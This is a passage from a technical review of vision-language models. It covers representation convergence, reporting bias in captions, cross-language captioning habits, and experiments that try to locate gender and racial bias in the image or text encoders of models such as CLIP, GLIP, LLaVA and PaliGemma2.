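where $s$ is the score with the true pairs. If shuffled data reached 0.30 and the true pairs scored 0.44, the calibrated score would be 0.20.

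Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the strength of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation for mutual kNN stayed near 0.85, and cycle-kNN also still rose with language model strength. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models come to share local neighbourhoods but not overall geometry.

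The result supports Zhang and colleagues' use of cycle-kNN by showing that it picks up a real relation between pictures and text. But Gröger and colleagues tested whether cycle-kNN scores rise with model strength, not whether one direction scores higher than the other. Their work also weakens the CKA ranking of agreement within modalities, because Zhang and colleagues used raw scores and large language models have very long embeddings. The mutual kNN ranking is less vulnerable to this problem.

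*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the contrast between local and overall structure. It argues that the earlier comparison was confounded because mutual kNN depends only on which items are neighbours, while CKA also depends on how similar they are. For a fairer test of overall structure, the paper computes each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, and counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this overlap also generally increased with model size, and it closely tracked mutual kNN (rank correlation 0.968 across the 204 pairs).

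Next, they required the models to agree on distances as well. After rescaling each model's distances to a common range, they gave each shared link a weight of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log(d_X/d_Y)|}{h}\right)$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its lengths in the two models and $h$ sets the tolerance. With $h=1$, a link twice as long in one model as in the other retains half its weight, and about 85% of the original agreement remained. With $h=0.01$, a difference of just 1% cuts the weight to 37%, and less than 6% of the agreement remained. Such a strict test is bound to lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The more informative finding is that the rise with model size flattened as the test became stricter. Larger models increasingly agree on which things belong together, but much less on how far apart they are.

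These studies all relied mainly on the same kind of small test, with about a thousand picture–caption pairs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, asked what happens with more pairs. In a small collection, the vision model and the language model may both match a photograph of a car to the same other car because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make of car. Both are good matches, but the two models no longer pick the same item.

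The mutual-kNN score at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 with 1,024 picture-text pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 against each other in the same enlarged collections, so the drop is not just a side effect of having more items to choose from. When the researchers let $k$ grow with the collection, always taking the nearest 1%, the agreement between pictures and text stayed stable. This is about the same share as ten neighbours out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original test measured agreement on broad categories, and that the same is true of the "local" agreement of Gröger and colleagues.

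The upward trend has weakened too. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 pairs. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests, the newer ones didn't follow the trend suggested by the older ones, and their agreement with vision levelled out. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction. The vision model stayed fixed in each comparison, so agreement might still grow if language and vision models improved together.

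These results matter for the directional gap, which Zhang and colleagues measured with about a thousand items and ten neighbours. The gap may reflect how pictures and text sort things into broad categories. Koepke and colleagues used symmetric measures in their main tests, so those tests don't show whether a gap would remain among millions of items.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether poor captions were to blame. They gave ImageNet photographs machine-written captions of up to 500 words and compared the order of all the distances in the vision model and the language model. Longer captions improved the agreement between pictures and text, but it stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, having reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Among pictures of a single category, the figure was 77–85%, which fits poorly with the researchers' view that the two modalities differ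 most in fine detail. That view rests mainly on the enlarged collections, where the models still agreed on broad groups but no longer on close matches.

If that evidence holds up, a vision model trained without captions arranges things within a category in its own way, and a stronger language model does not change that arrangement. Such a model could distinguish two vessels even if a language has only one word for both. An encoder trained to match captions has much less freedom to do this, because its training rewards agreement with the words.

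## How do social and cultural habits get from text into the anchor?

An encoder trained on captions learns which pictures belong together from text that people usually wrote for other purposes. A shop writes a caption to sell a shoe, and a traveller writes one to amuse friends, so neither needs to list what readers can already see. The encoder is trained to match pictures to what these people chose to mention, in the words their language offers.

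### What writers leave out

People who describe a picture tend to skip whatever seems obvious or unimportant, a habit that researchers call reporting bias. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) give the example that a writer may call a scooter yellow but will rarely call bananas yellow, because most bananas are. They compared the captions in MS-COCO with separate labels for the objects in the same photographs. Caption writers mentioned the kind of object they left out most often only about half the time it appeared. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) found that 500 densely labelled photographs contained about eight main objects on average, and that a caption named 2.7 of them.

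Misra and colleagues separate two things that captions mix together. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{word}\mid\text{picture})=P(\text{present}\mid\text{picture})\times P(\text{word}\mid\text{present, picture})$$

The probability that a caption mentions something is the probability that it is in the picture multiplied by the probability that a writer would bother to mention it if it were. Ordinary training on captions teaches a system only the product. A low score for "yellow" can then mean either that nothing yellow is visible or that the yellow thing is a banana, whose color writers rarely mention.

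*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) explains the omissions with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. For example, a fan might caption a photograph "at the game today!" without counting the people in it. The researchers searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image–text pairs from the web, for keywords that indicate commonly omitted details, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 0.1% of captions state where one thing is relative to another, 0.1% state what is absent, 0.2% state what comes before or after, and 1.7% give a count. By comparison, the single word "black" occurs in 3.2% of captions.

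Collecting more captions of the same kind does not fill these gaps, because new writers have the same habits. Across 32 CLIP-style models of different sizes, more computation improved counting but did little or nothing for the other three skills. Yet language can express all of this. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption 100 photographs from MS-COCO. Under the dataset's original instructions, two captions in 100 stated what was absent and two referred to an earlier or later event. When the instructions asked for such details, the figures rose to 52 and 44.

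### Whom writers single out

Reporting bias becomes social when writers treat one group as too ordinary to mention. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared Dutch, English and German captions for 1,014 photographs. In all three languages, writers often described people as "black" or "Asian", but they described someone as white only to contrast them with another person in the picture, with just five exceptions, all in English.

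The researchers suggest that white is the default because white people are the majority in all three countries. They describe two earlier projects that support this explanation by showing that the default depends on who is writing. English writers had called a woman "Asian", but Chinese writers described her as "middle-aged". Japanese writers used "foreign" and "overseas" so often for MS-COCO photographs that the organisers changed their guidelines to stop it. Some of the labels also have a simpler explanation, since many of the pictures show traditional dress and writers paid to describe them have to find something to say.

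Writers also guess at roles. In all three languages, they often took a woman with an infant to be the mother. One German writer described two air stewards in trouser suits as lesbians. Contrastive training treats such guesses like any other caption. An odd guess by one person has little effect among millions of captions, but the encoder can lower its loss by learning a guess that most writers share.

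### What speakers of different languages mention

To compare languages fairly, researchers need captions of the same pictures, so that differences in surroundings are not mistaken for differences in description. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, used 3,600 photographs from around the world with captions in 31 languages. They translated the captions into English and measured how often writers mentioned visible things. Much of the pattern was the same across languages. Writers mentioned animals, food and people about two-thirds of the time when they were visible, but jewellery only 7% of the time. Languages varied most in how often their speakers mentioned the sky, plants and mountains, which are usually in the background.

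The sample was larger for English and Japanese, because Japanese writers had produced their own captions for the MS-COCO photographs. Japanese writers mentioned clothing 2.09 times as often as English writers did, and English writers mentioned buildings 1.42 times as often as Japanese writers did. The two projects gave their writers different instructions, which could explain part of this. But Japanese writers also mentioned clothing more in the 31-language collection, where the instructions were the same. That collection had only two writers per language, so neither comparison is conclusive alone, but together they make a real difference likely.

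*Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023) uses the same collection to study seven languages. Sets of captions in three languages named an average of 4.35 different objects per picture, 46% more than the 2.98 in single-language sets. Any two languages shared 63.1% of their objects. Each language had so few writers that a three-language set drew on more people than a single-language set, and the extra person may account for part of the increase. But all the writers could read English and saw the same sample caption first, which probably made their descriptions more alike.

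Ye and colleagues also translated each language's captions into English and fine-tuned a version of a captioning model on each set. Each version did best on test captions from the same source language. It had learned what speakers of that language tend to mention, even though its training captions were all in English.

Languages also differ in how finely they name a thing. Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025), in *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, give the example of an object that an English speaker calls a lunch box and a Japanese speaker calls, more specifically, a bento box. Translating the English caption into Japanese produces Japanese words but keeps the English speaker's choice of category and detail. A system trained on such translations can be fluent in Japanese and still describe pictures as an English speaker would. (English dominates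 the large web collections, and a later section considers what changes when developers use other languages.)

These differences correspond only loosely to cultures. Berger and Ponti found that languages spoken close together had more similar habits, but the correlation with geographical distance was only 0.34. Some omissions also seem to be common to all languages. Kamath and colleagues found that a CLIP model trained partly on translated non-English captions did worse than its English-only counterpart on position, counting and time, and slightly better on negation. The counting test used pictures from the English model's training data, which may have given that model an advantage. Still, adding languages widens the range of objects that captions name but does not supply the kinds of information that people leave out in every language.

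### What language models add

CLIP's text encoder learned its associations from captions alone. Systems such as LLaVA and *TextME* use a language model already trained on a vast amount of other text, and that model's habits are in place before it processes any images.

Researchers first measured such habits in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd* (2018) describes a 2016 study of embeddings built from Google News that found marked gender stereotypes in words that should be neutral, such as "nurse" and "engineer". Removing these stereotypes is awkward because some words, such as "king" and "queen", should keep their gender.

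Reporting bias distorts plain text too. Kamath and colleagues note that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", so word counts alone give the wrong idea of what bananas look like. Earlier work on what language models know about colour had the same flaw, because it took its correct answers from Wikipedia word counts. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) therefore asked people for the correct answers instead.

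Language models now write captions too, including some used to train *OpenShape*. These captions can still carry human habits because the models learned from human text. GPT-4 wrote much of the training text for LLaVA-1.5 under instructions that asked for counts and positions. Kamath and colleagues found number words in 12.4% of that training text, but estimate that only 6.0% contains a real and correct count. Machine descriptions also repeat the uneven labelling of people. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), models often used "Black" or "African-American" for Black people but did not use "white" or "Caucasian" for white people in matching scenes.

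### How frequencies become distances

Contrastive training turns these habits into geometry, and for an ideal model we can work out exactly how. Take a picture $x$ and a batch of $N$ captions. One is the picture's own, which we can treat as a random draw from the captions people would write for it, with probabilities $p(y\mid x)$. The others are random draws from the whole collection, with probabilities $p(y)$. Someone who knew all these probabilities would give caption $j$ the following chance of being the right one:

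$$\frac{p(y_j\mid x)/p(y_j)}{\sum_{k}p(y_k\mid x)/p(y_k)}$$

A caption is a good candidate if people write it much more often for this picture than for pictures in general. The model's own estimate has the same form, with $e^{s(x,y)/\tau}$ in place of each ratio, where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ the temperature. The loss is lowest when the two agree in every batch. This requires $s/\tau$ to equal the logarithm of the ratio, plus a term that is the same for all captions of a given picture. The other half of the loss, which picks the right picture for a caption, requires the extra term to be the same for all pictures as well. It must therefore be a single constant:

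$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+c$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information from the previous section. For a fixed caption, $p(y)$ is the same for every picture, so a search ranks pictures by $p(y\mid x)$, the probability that someone would write that caption for that picture.

Suppose a collection has a million picture-caption pairs, 400,000 with a picture of a woman and 600,000 with a picture of a man. The word "nurse" appears in 10,000 of the captions, and 8,000 of those belong to pictures of women. Suppose for now that gender is the only relevant thing the encoder can detect.

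| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Captions that say "nurse" | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of pictures | 2% | 0.33% |
| Share divided by the overall 1% | 2 | 1/3 |
| Logarithm | 0.69 | −1.10 |

The gap between the two logarithms is ln 6, or about 1.79. Multiplying this gap by the temperature gives the difference in cosine similarity, which is 0.018 at a temperature of 0.01.

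Even a difference this small can affect search results, because they are ranked by score. Suppose a man's photograph shows the uniform and the ward more clearly than a woman's, and therefore scores 0.010 higher for "nurse". If gender adds 0.018 to the woman's score, her photograph ranks above his by 0.008. A page of results could fill up with women in this way even though no caption contains a false or hostile word.

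The two effects add up like this only if the uniform and the person's gender are independent clues. If the uniform identified every nurse beyond doubt, and writers used the word equally for men and women who wore it, gender would add no information and the gap would vanish. If writers instead say "nurse" for 60% of the women they see in hospital scrubs and 20% of the men, the ratio is 3 even between pictures that show the same clothes and ward, and the difference in cosine is 0.011. Better vision cannot remove this difference, because it comes from how writers use the word, or from real differences in jobs that the clothes do not show.

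Reporting bias works the same way. If writers say "yellow" for half of yellow scooters and 2% of yellow bananas, the gap is ln 25, or 0.032 in cosine, and a search for "yellow" favours the scooter. The habit of not mentioning that a person is white should likewise weaken the link between pictures of white people and the word "white". In two of the three sets of faces in *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), CLIP matched just over half of the white faces better with "a photo of a person" than with "a photo of a white person".

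Real models come fairly close to the derivation's ideal in at least one respect. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* by Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found that the share of women in the pictures paired with a word explained 57–71% of the variation across words in how strongly CLIP linked them with one gender. It measured that link as a difference in average similarity, similar to the measure Caliskan and colleagues used for word embeddings in 2017. The next section covers these results in detail.

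### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes unlimited data. If a collection has no picture of a man captioned "nurse", the log-ratio is minus infinity, which no cosine can match. For rare words, the network has to generalise from similar words, so an association with "nurse" could spread to a rare word such as "midwife".

The number of pictures of each group matters for the same reason. With finite data, a network learns less reliable associations for groups it rarely encounters. In the ideal case, the number has no effect, because doubling the number of men along with their captions leaves the gap at ln 6. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) examined part of MS-COCO and found 9.2 times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people. That imbalance comes from the choice of photographs, so rewriting the captions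 would not correct it.

Real encoders also have limited capacity. An embedding with 512 numbers cannot reproduce every possible table of log-ratios for millions of pictures and captions, so training produces only an approximation. CLIP also gives each caption a single point, although a word like "dog" covers many different animals and photographs, as Ju, Andersson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploiting the Asymmetric Uncertainty Structure of Pre-trained VLMs on the Unit Hypersphere*.

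The formula includes frequencies but not their causes. If four out of five nurses in the photographed hospitals are women and every caption is accurate, the gap is the same as if writers had left out the word "nurse" when captioning photos of male nurses. Whether a gap that comes from accurate captions counts as a bias depends on the task.

### When captions name fewer attributes

In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) tested directly how embeddings change when captions omit details. They call the mismatch between detailed pictures and sparse captions "information imbalance", which is unrelated to the measure of the same name that Acevedo and colleagues used. For full control, they made pictures of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Every caption named the digit. The team kept the pictures the same and varied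 how many of the other five attributes the captions named.

They measured how far the embeddings favoured objects over attributes with a score that, for pictures, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\overline{\left(s^{+}-s^{-}\right)}_{\text{objects}}-\frac{1}{2}\,\overline{\left(s^{+}-s^{-}\right)}_{\text{attributes}}$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the average similarity of pictures that share an object or attribute, $s^{-}$ is the average similarity of pictures that do not, and the bar denotes the average over all objects or all attributes. A positive score means that sharing a digit raises the similarity of two pictures more than sharing a colour or a size does.

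As captions named fewer attributes, this bias towards objects grew, accuracy fell, and the image and text embeddings moved further apart. The bias was stronger in the image encoder. Its input doesn't show which attributes a caption will mention, so it performs best by emphasising whatever captions nearly always contain. The text encoder receives the caption itself and can encode all of it.

Schrodi and colleagues attribute the effect to the probability of a word given the picture, the same quantity that ranks pictures in the ideal case. A word's overall frequency does not explain it, because attribute words are more common than object words in LAION-2B, yet most models trained on web captions favour objects. To test their explanation, they trained five models on the digits. For each model, a different feature was named in every caption. Each model favoured its own feature, whether that was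 colour, thickness or something else.

They also trained three CLIP models on real web pictures, one each with full, half and quarter captions. The shorter the captions, the larger the gap between picture and text embeddings, and retrieval was clearly worse with half captions than with full ones. None of these experiments varied the writers' culture. But Japanese writers mention clothing twice as often as English writers do, so clothing in English data is much like an attribute that most of the digit captions leave out. An image encoder trained on English captions therefore gets less training signal about clothing.

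Across 98 existing models, Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between bias towards objects and ability to recognise attributes, and models that were better at recognising objects were generally better at recognising attributes too. A model can therefore rank pictures mainly by the things people usually name and still retain enough detail to answer a question about the rest.

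## How much of the bias in image–text models comes from the text?

If an image search for "nurse" returns mostly women, caption writers may have used the word more readily for women than for men. People may also have posted more photographs of female nurses, and developers may have filtered the dataset in a way that favoured those pictures. Contrastive training combines these influences into a single set of similarities, so to estimate how much the text contributes, researchers have to change or remove one influence and measure how the bias changes.

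The answer also depends on where researchers measure the bias. They can look for uneven distances in the embeddings, such as faces of one group lying closer to unpleasant words than faces of another. They can also look for uneven patterns in what a system produces, such as the pictures it returns or the labels it assigns. Uneven distances affect people only when a system uses them, and further training for a particular task can weaken them or add new associations.

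### From embeddings to search results

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, measured both kinds of bias in two sizes of CLIP and in BLIP-2, a later image–text model. For the embeddings they used an association test. It takes after the Implicit Association Test in psychology, which measures how quickly people pair a group with pleasant or unpleasant things. For an item $w$, such as a face, and two sets of attributes, such as pleasant words $A$ and unpleasant words $B$, the score is

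$$\frac{\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\text{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

An item's score is the difference between its average similarities to the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of all those similarities. If a face has an average cosine similarity of 0.21 with the pleasant words and 0.23 with the unpleasant ones, and the standard deviation is 0.02, its score is −1.

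In one experiment, the researchers used 1,000 pictures for each of six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. They put the 25 most positive and 25 most negative words from a rated word list into neutral sentences, such as "This is the word happy", and scored every face against them. Then they had the model retrieve the 500 sentences closest to each face, from a collection built on about 20,000 words, and averaged the human ratings of the retrieved words. Within each group, they calculated the rank correlation between the faces' scores and these averages. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the faces in the same order, so the faces with the lowest scores also retrieved the most negative words.

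They repeated this using words to retrieve pictures, and using names of social groups in place of pleasant and unpleasant words. The correlation averaged 0.83 over 114 analyses. Forty-two of these were baselines, such as checking whether pleasant pictures retrieved pleasant words. In the four experiments on bias itself, the averages ranged from 0.78 to 0.91.

Some correlation is almost guaranteed, because both measurements use the same cosines. Ghate and colleagues respond that the link is not trivial, since its strength varied between groups. In BLIP-2, for example, the correlation fell to 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men when the model retrieved pictures using phrases that named the group. Each correlation compares items within a single group, so it does not measure the size of any bias. The group averages are more informative about size. On a standardised scale, Black women had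 the most negative associations (−1.43), followed by Black men (−1.31), while White men and women scored about 0.45 and Asian women 1.21.

The researchers acknowledge that their design "does not fully establish causality", and they do not study where the biases come from. They use "propagation" to mean that a bias passes from embeddings to outcomes. Both retrieval directions start from finished embeddings, so neither shows whether a bias passed from text into images.

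The link between bias in embeddings and bias in outcomes may be weaker in other settings. Ghate and colleagues studied models used without further training, and they cite earlier work that found weaker links in fine-tuned models. In one case, reducing the bias in a language model before fine-tuning did little to prevent discriminatory results afterwards.

### From training data to embeddings

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, looked one step further back. They tested 131 CLIP-style models that developers had trained on 26 datasets. Their version of the association test compares two groups of items, $X$ and $Y$:

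$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

Here $s(w)$ is the numerator of the earlier fraction, the difference between an item's average similarities to pleasant and unpleasant things. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The 26 tests compared flowers with insects, musical instruments with weapons, and groups of people by race, gender and age, using different combinations of pictures and words. About 79% of the 3,406 results were in the same direction as the biases psychologists find in people.

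A regression then related $d$ to each model's features. The researchers used the CC12M dataset as the reference because they expected it to produce the least bias. Models trained on DFN, whose creators used a neural network to select the image–text pairs, scored 0.61 higher. Models trained on seven other families of datasets scored between 0.31 and 0.40 higher. Architecture, parameter count and dataset size had no significant effect.

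So the choice of data matters, but a dataset contains both captions and pictures, so its effect can't be attributed to the text alone. The creators of CC12M replaced people's names in captions with the word "person", which removed some clues about social groups. Ghate and colleagues suggest that this change to the captions may have reduced the bias, but they did not test it, and CC12M also differs from the other collections in its pictures and selection rules.

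Selecting training data can introduce its own bias. In *Biases Propagate*, Ghate and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Hong and colleagues as finding that CLIP-based filters exclude data about marginalised groups more often than data about well-represented Western ones. Such a filter can change which people a model learns about without altering any captions or photographs.

The regression also pools all the tests, including harmless ones on flowers and weapons. Better-performing models had stronger associations in these harmless tests, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. For gender, both significant correlations with performance were negative. Part of the higher "bias" from carefully filtered data may therefore come from models distinguishing flowers from insects more accurately.

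Another result suggests that the models' image associations are not simply copied from their text associations. In tests that used only pictures, the models on average associated older people with pleasant things, but in tests that used only words, they favoured young people. The researchers suggest this is because the text tests used old-fashioned names, which are rare in training data. The choice of test materials could also affect other results. In tests that paired pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, the average racial association across the 131 models was the opposite of the usual human one, although the three models in the retrieval study linked Black people with negative content. The two studies used different faces and pooled their results differently.

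Girrbach and colleagues examined the training data more directly by labelling the people in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image–text pairs. The share of women in the pictures paired with a word explained more than half of the variation in CLIP's gender associations, which is good evidence that the models learn associations present in their data. But the share of women depends on both the photographs and the captions, so this figure does not show how much of the bias comes from text. The unexplained variation does not measure what the algorithm adds either, because some of it may reflect indirect associations or errors in the labels.

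### Hiding the people or rewording the prompt

To separate the two sides, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, worked with GLIP, a model that finds objects in pictures. It receives a picture and a list of category names, and marks where it detects each one. They measured gender bias through false positives, cases in which the model reports an object that is not there:

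$$\text{bias}=\sum_{\text{objects}}\left|\text{FPR}(\text{object, men})-\text{FPR}(\text{object, women})\right|$$

FPR is the false-positive rate in pictures of men or of women. If the model wrongly reports a handbag in 5% of pictures of women and 2% of pictures of men, handbags add 0.03 to the total. For 66 kinds of objects in MS-COCO, the total was 1.434, an average difference of about two percentage points per object. Random splits within one gender gave totals of only 0.278 for men and 0.359 for women, so chance does not explain the result.

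They then removed gender information from one input at a time, either masking the people in the pictures or replacing "man" and "woman" in the text with "person". Masking people reduced the bias by 32.6% on MS-COCO and 13.0% on PASCAL-SENTENCE, a smaller dataset. Rewording the text reduced it by 15.5% and 5.6%.

The researchers used causal mediation analysis to find where in the model this effect arose. They kept the original picture as input but set attention heads in the image encoder to the state they would have had if the person were masked. If the bias falls, gender information must reach the output through those heads. This change produced about 53% of the effect of masking the person in the picture itself. In a separate test, they blurred gender information inside one encoder at a time. Bias on MS-COCO fell by 22.0% with the image encoder blurred and by 7.8% with the text encoder blurred.

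Weng and colleagues conclude that images contribute more to the bias than text does, but they note that the simple text probably affected this result. Stereotypes have little chance to appear in the text encoder's output when the text is only a list of categories. The change to the images is also larger than the change to the text, because masking a person removes clothes, posture and anything in front of the body as well as gender. Some of the improvement may come from removing those other clues.

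### Retraining one encoder

Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, changed the models' weights instead. They fine-tuned each encoder separately on examples that contradict stereotypes, with the rest of the model frozen. They counted the encoder whose fine-tuning reduced bias more as the more biased one. The training examples were celebrity portraits with captions about features such as beards, smiles and age. They tested the models on VisoGender, where a model has to identify the gender of people in pictures of various occupations. The gender gap is the difference between its accuracy for men and for women.

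The results below are for the harder half of the test, in which each picture shows two people with different roles. PaliGemma2 is a Google model that connects an image encoder to a language model.

| Part retrained | CLIP accuracy | CLIP gap | PaliGemma2 accuracy | PaliGemma2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Text side | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Image side | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
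| Both | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

Retraining the image encoder narrowed the gap most in CLIP, but in PaliGemma2 retraining the text side did. Kavuri and colleagues suggest that the relative sizes of the two sides explain this. PaliGemma2's text side has 2.5 billion parameters and its image encoder only 0.5 billion, whereas CLIP's two sides are similar in size. The experiment may therefore partly measure how much of the model the training could change, rather than where the bias was.

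The gap can also shrink because the model becomes less accurate. On pictures of one person, retraining PaliGemma2's image encoder reduced the gap from 0.33 to 0.03, but average accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.40. The model was wrong about men and women at nearly the same rate, but it was hardly fairer. Retraining its text side gave a gap of 0.01 with an accuracy of 0.99, so the evidence for this model points much more strongly to the text side.

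The paper describes the result for CLIP as consistent across methods, but its figures are less clear. A different method, which subtracts the weight changes learned from stereotypical examples, gave the smallest two-person gap when applied to the text encoder. However, accuracy dropped to 0.06, so the result is weak evidence about either encoder. The reported numbers also contain small inconsistencies. The unmodified CLIP model has accuracies of 0.41 for men and 0.65 for women, a difference of 0.24, but the table gives the gap as 0.30.

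### Rerouting attention

Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ViD*, attribute the bias mainly to language. They studied LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Shikra, which all use a language model to generate text about pictures. They argue that stereotypes the language model learned from its earlier training on text can override what the picture shows. For example, the model may call a guard "he" even though the photograph shows a woman.

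The method changes how attention flows between image and text tokens while the model generates text, without retraining the model. On FACET, a collection of photographs labelled with people's occupations and other attributes, the bias score fell 14.7%, from 0.1142 to 0.0974. When the test combined occupation with skin tone and hair, the reduction was 10.3%.

Zhao and colleagues also compared several ways of restricting attention in LLaVA, using 5,000 pictures with equal numbers of men and women. They scored these on a different scale, where 1 is best.

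| Attention pattern | Score | Answers that gave a gender | Men / women named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.9274 | 100% | 2,474 / 2,526 |
| Image only | 0.9995 | 9.3% | 208 / 258 |
| Text only | 0.9988 | 4.9% | 154 / 90 |
| From image to text | 0.9908 | 95.8% | 2,305 / 2,486 |
| From text to image | 0.9994 | 0.2% | 5 / 4 |
| Both directions | 0.9938 | 90.4% | 2,118 / 2,400 |

The three highest scores came from settings in which the model rarely gave a gender, so the score alone is misleading. In the text-only setting, 63% of the gendered answers were male, which fits the idea of a male default in language. But there were only 244 such answers, and they may not be typical of the rest.

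Zhao and colleagues' results support their method better than they support the claim that language causes the bias. The researchers prefer the image-to-text pattern because it combines a high score with frequent answers, but letting information flow both ways gave a slightly better score, with somewhat fewer answers. The improvement therefore does not seem to require blocking the influence of text on image features. More attention to the picture would also help a model get people's gender right whatever had caused its mistakes. The researchers call their causal diagram a "conceptual heuristic" and based it on knowledge of the architecture, not on data.

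### Why the answers differ

These models use text in different ways. GLIP received a list of object names, while LLaVA used a large language model that had already learned from a vast amount of writing, so the text side probably doesn't contribute equally to the bias in both. The measures also cover different mistakes, such as reporting a handbag that is not there or calling a female guard "he".

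There is a more basic difficulty in assigning shares. In CLIP, the difference between a woman's and a man's similarity to the word "nurse" is

$$(u_{\text{woman}}-u_{\text{man}})\cdot v_{\text{nurse}}$$

where each $u$ is a picture's embedding and $v$ is the word's. Suppose the pictures differ only in one coordinate, by 0.2, and the word has the value 0.09 there. The difference in similarity is 0.018. Removing that coordinate from the pictures reduces it to zero, but so does removing it from the word. Each side appears to be responsible for 100% of the bias, because the bias exists only when both are present.

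GLIP combines its two inputs in a more complicated way, but Weng and colleagues observed a similar overlap. Changing both the image and text sides reduced the bias more than changing either one, but less than the sum of the separate reductions. Their percentages therefore can't be read as shares of the total bias.

These experiments also locate a bias in a finished model, but they don't identify its origin. If the bias comes entirely from caption writers who say "nurse" more readily for women, contrastive training can still lower its loss by adjusting the image encoder to place pictures of women closer to "nurse". A researcher who later masks the women, or retrains that encoder, will see the bias fall and may attribute the bias to the images. The reverse can also happen, because a text encoder trained on captions can pick up an imbalance in who was photographed.

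### Models that never saw a caption

Image-only models are a useful control because they are trained without captions. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, tested two such models, iGPT and SimCLRv2. iGPT learned to predict the next pixel in small pictures, and SimCLRv2 learned to match two altered versions of the same picture, for instance with different crops and colours. Both trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million web photographs, without its labels.

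They applied the association test using only pictures. To test gender and careers, they compared pictures of men and women with pictures of offices, homes and children. iGPT and SimCLRv2 both associated men more with careers and women more with family ($d$ = 0.62 and 0.74, respectively). Both models also associated Black people more with weapons and White people more with tools.

Of 15 biases known from psychology, eight appeared in at least one model. That count includes the harmless preference for flowers over insects and two versions of the weapon test. The significance threshold was a lenient 10%, but 13 of the 30 results passed it, when chance alone would produce about three. Results often differed between models. For example, iGPT strongly associated thin people with pleasant things, while SimCLRv2 showed no significant association.

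The number and choice of pictures mattered here too. The main test of race and pleasantness used six pictures per group and found no significant bias in either model. In a further test with 40 pictures per group, iGPT strongly associated White people with pleasant things ($d = 1.16$).

Steed and Caliskan trace such associations to how photographs portray people. They cite an analysis of OpenImages, a similar web collection, in which women appeared more often in homes and hotels and men more often on industrial and construction sites. A model that learns which visual features occur together can learn this pattern without any text. When the researchers had iGPT add bodies to artificial faces, 52.5% of the bodies generated for female faces wore a bikini or low-cut top, while 42.5% of those for male faces wore suits or other work clothes. The demonstration was small, with five faces of each gender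 and eight completions per face.

*Image Representations* thus shows that a model can acquire social biases without captions. *A Study on the Distribution of Social Biases in Self Supervised* (2022) similarly notes that training without labels avoids the biases in labels, but that large uncurated collections may still contain others. However, ImageNet's creators collected pictures to fit a list of named categories, so words influenced which photographs the models were trained on, even though the models never received those words.

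None of this shows how much bias captions add. To measure that, one would want to train models on the same pictures with and without text. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) made a partial version of this comparison, using labels instead of captions. They also trained SEER, an image-only model, on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram pictures from 192 countries.

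One test gave each model a face and checked whether the most similar face in another collection had the same gender. The table shows how much more often the genders matched for men than for women, and for people with lighter skin than for people with darker skin.

| Training | Gender gap | Skin-tone gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 24 points | 8 points |
| ImageNet without labels | 31 points | 11 points |
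| Instagram without labels | 9 points | 7 points |
| Instagram without labels, larger model | 2 points | 3 points |

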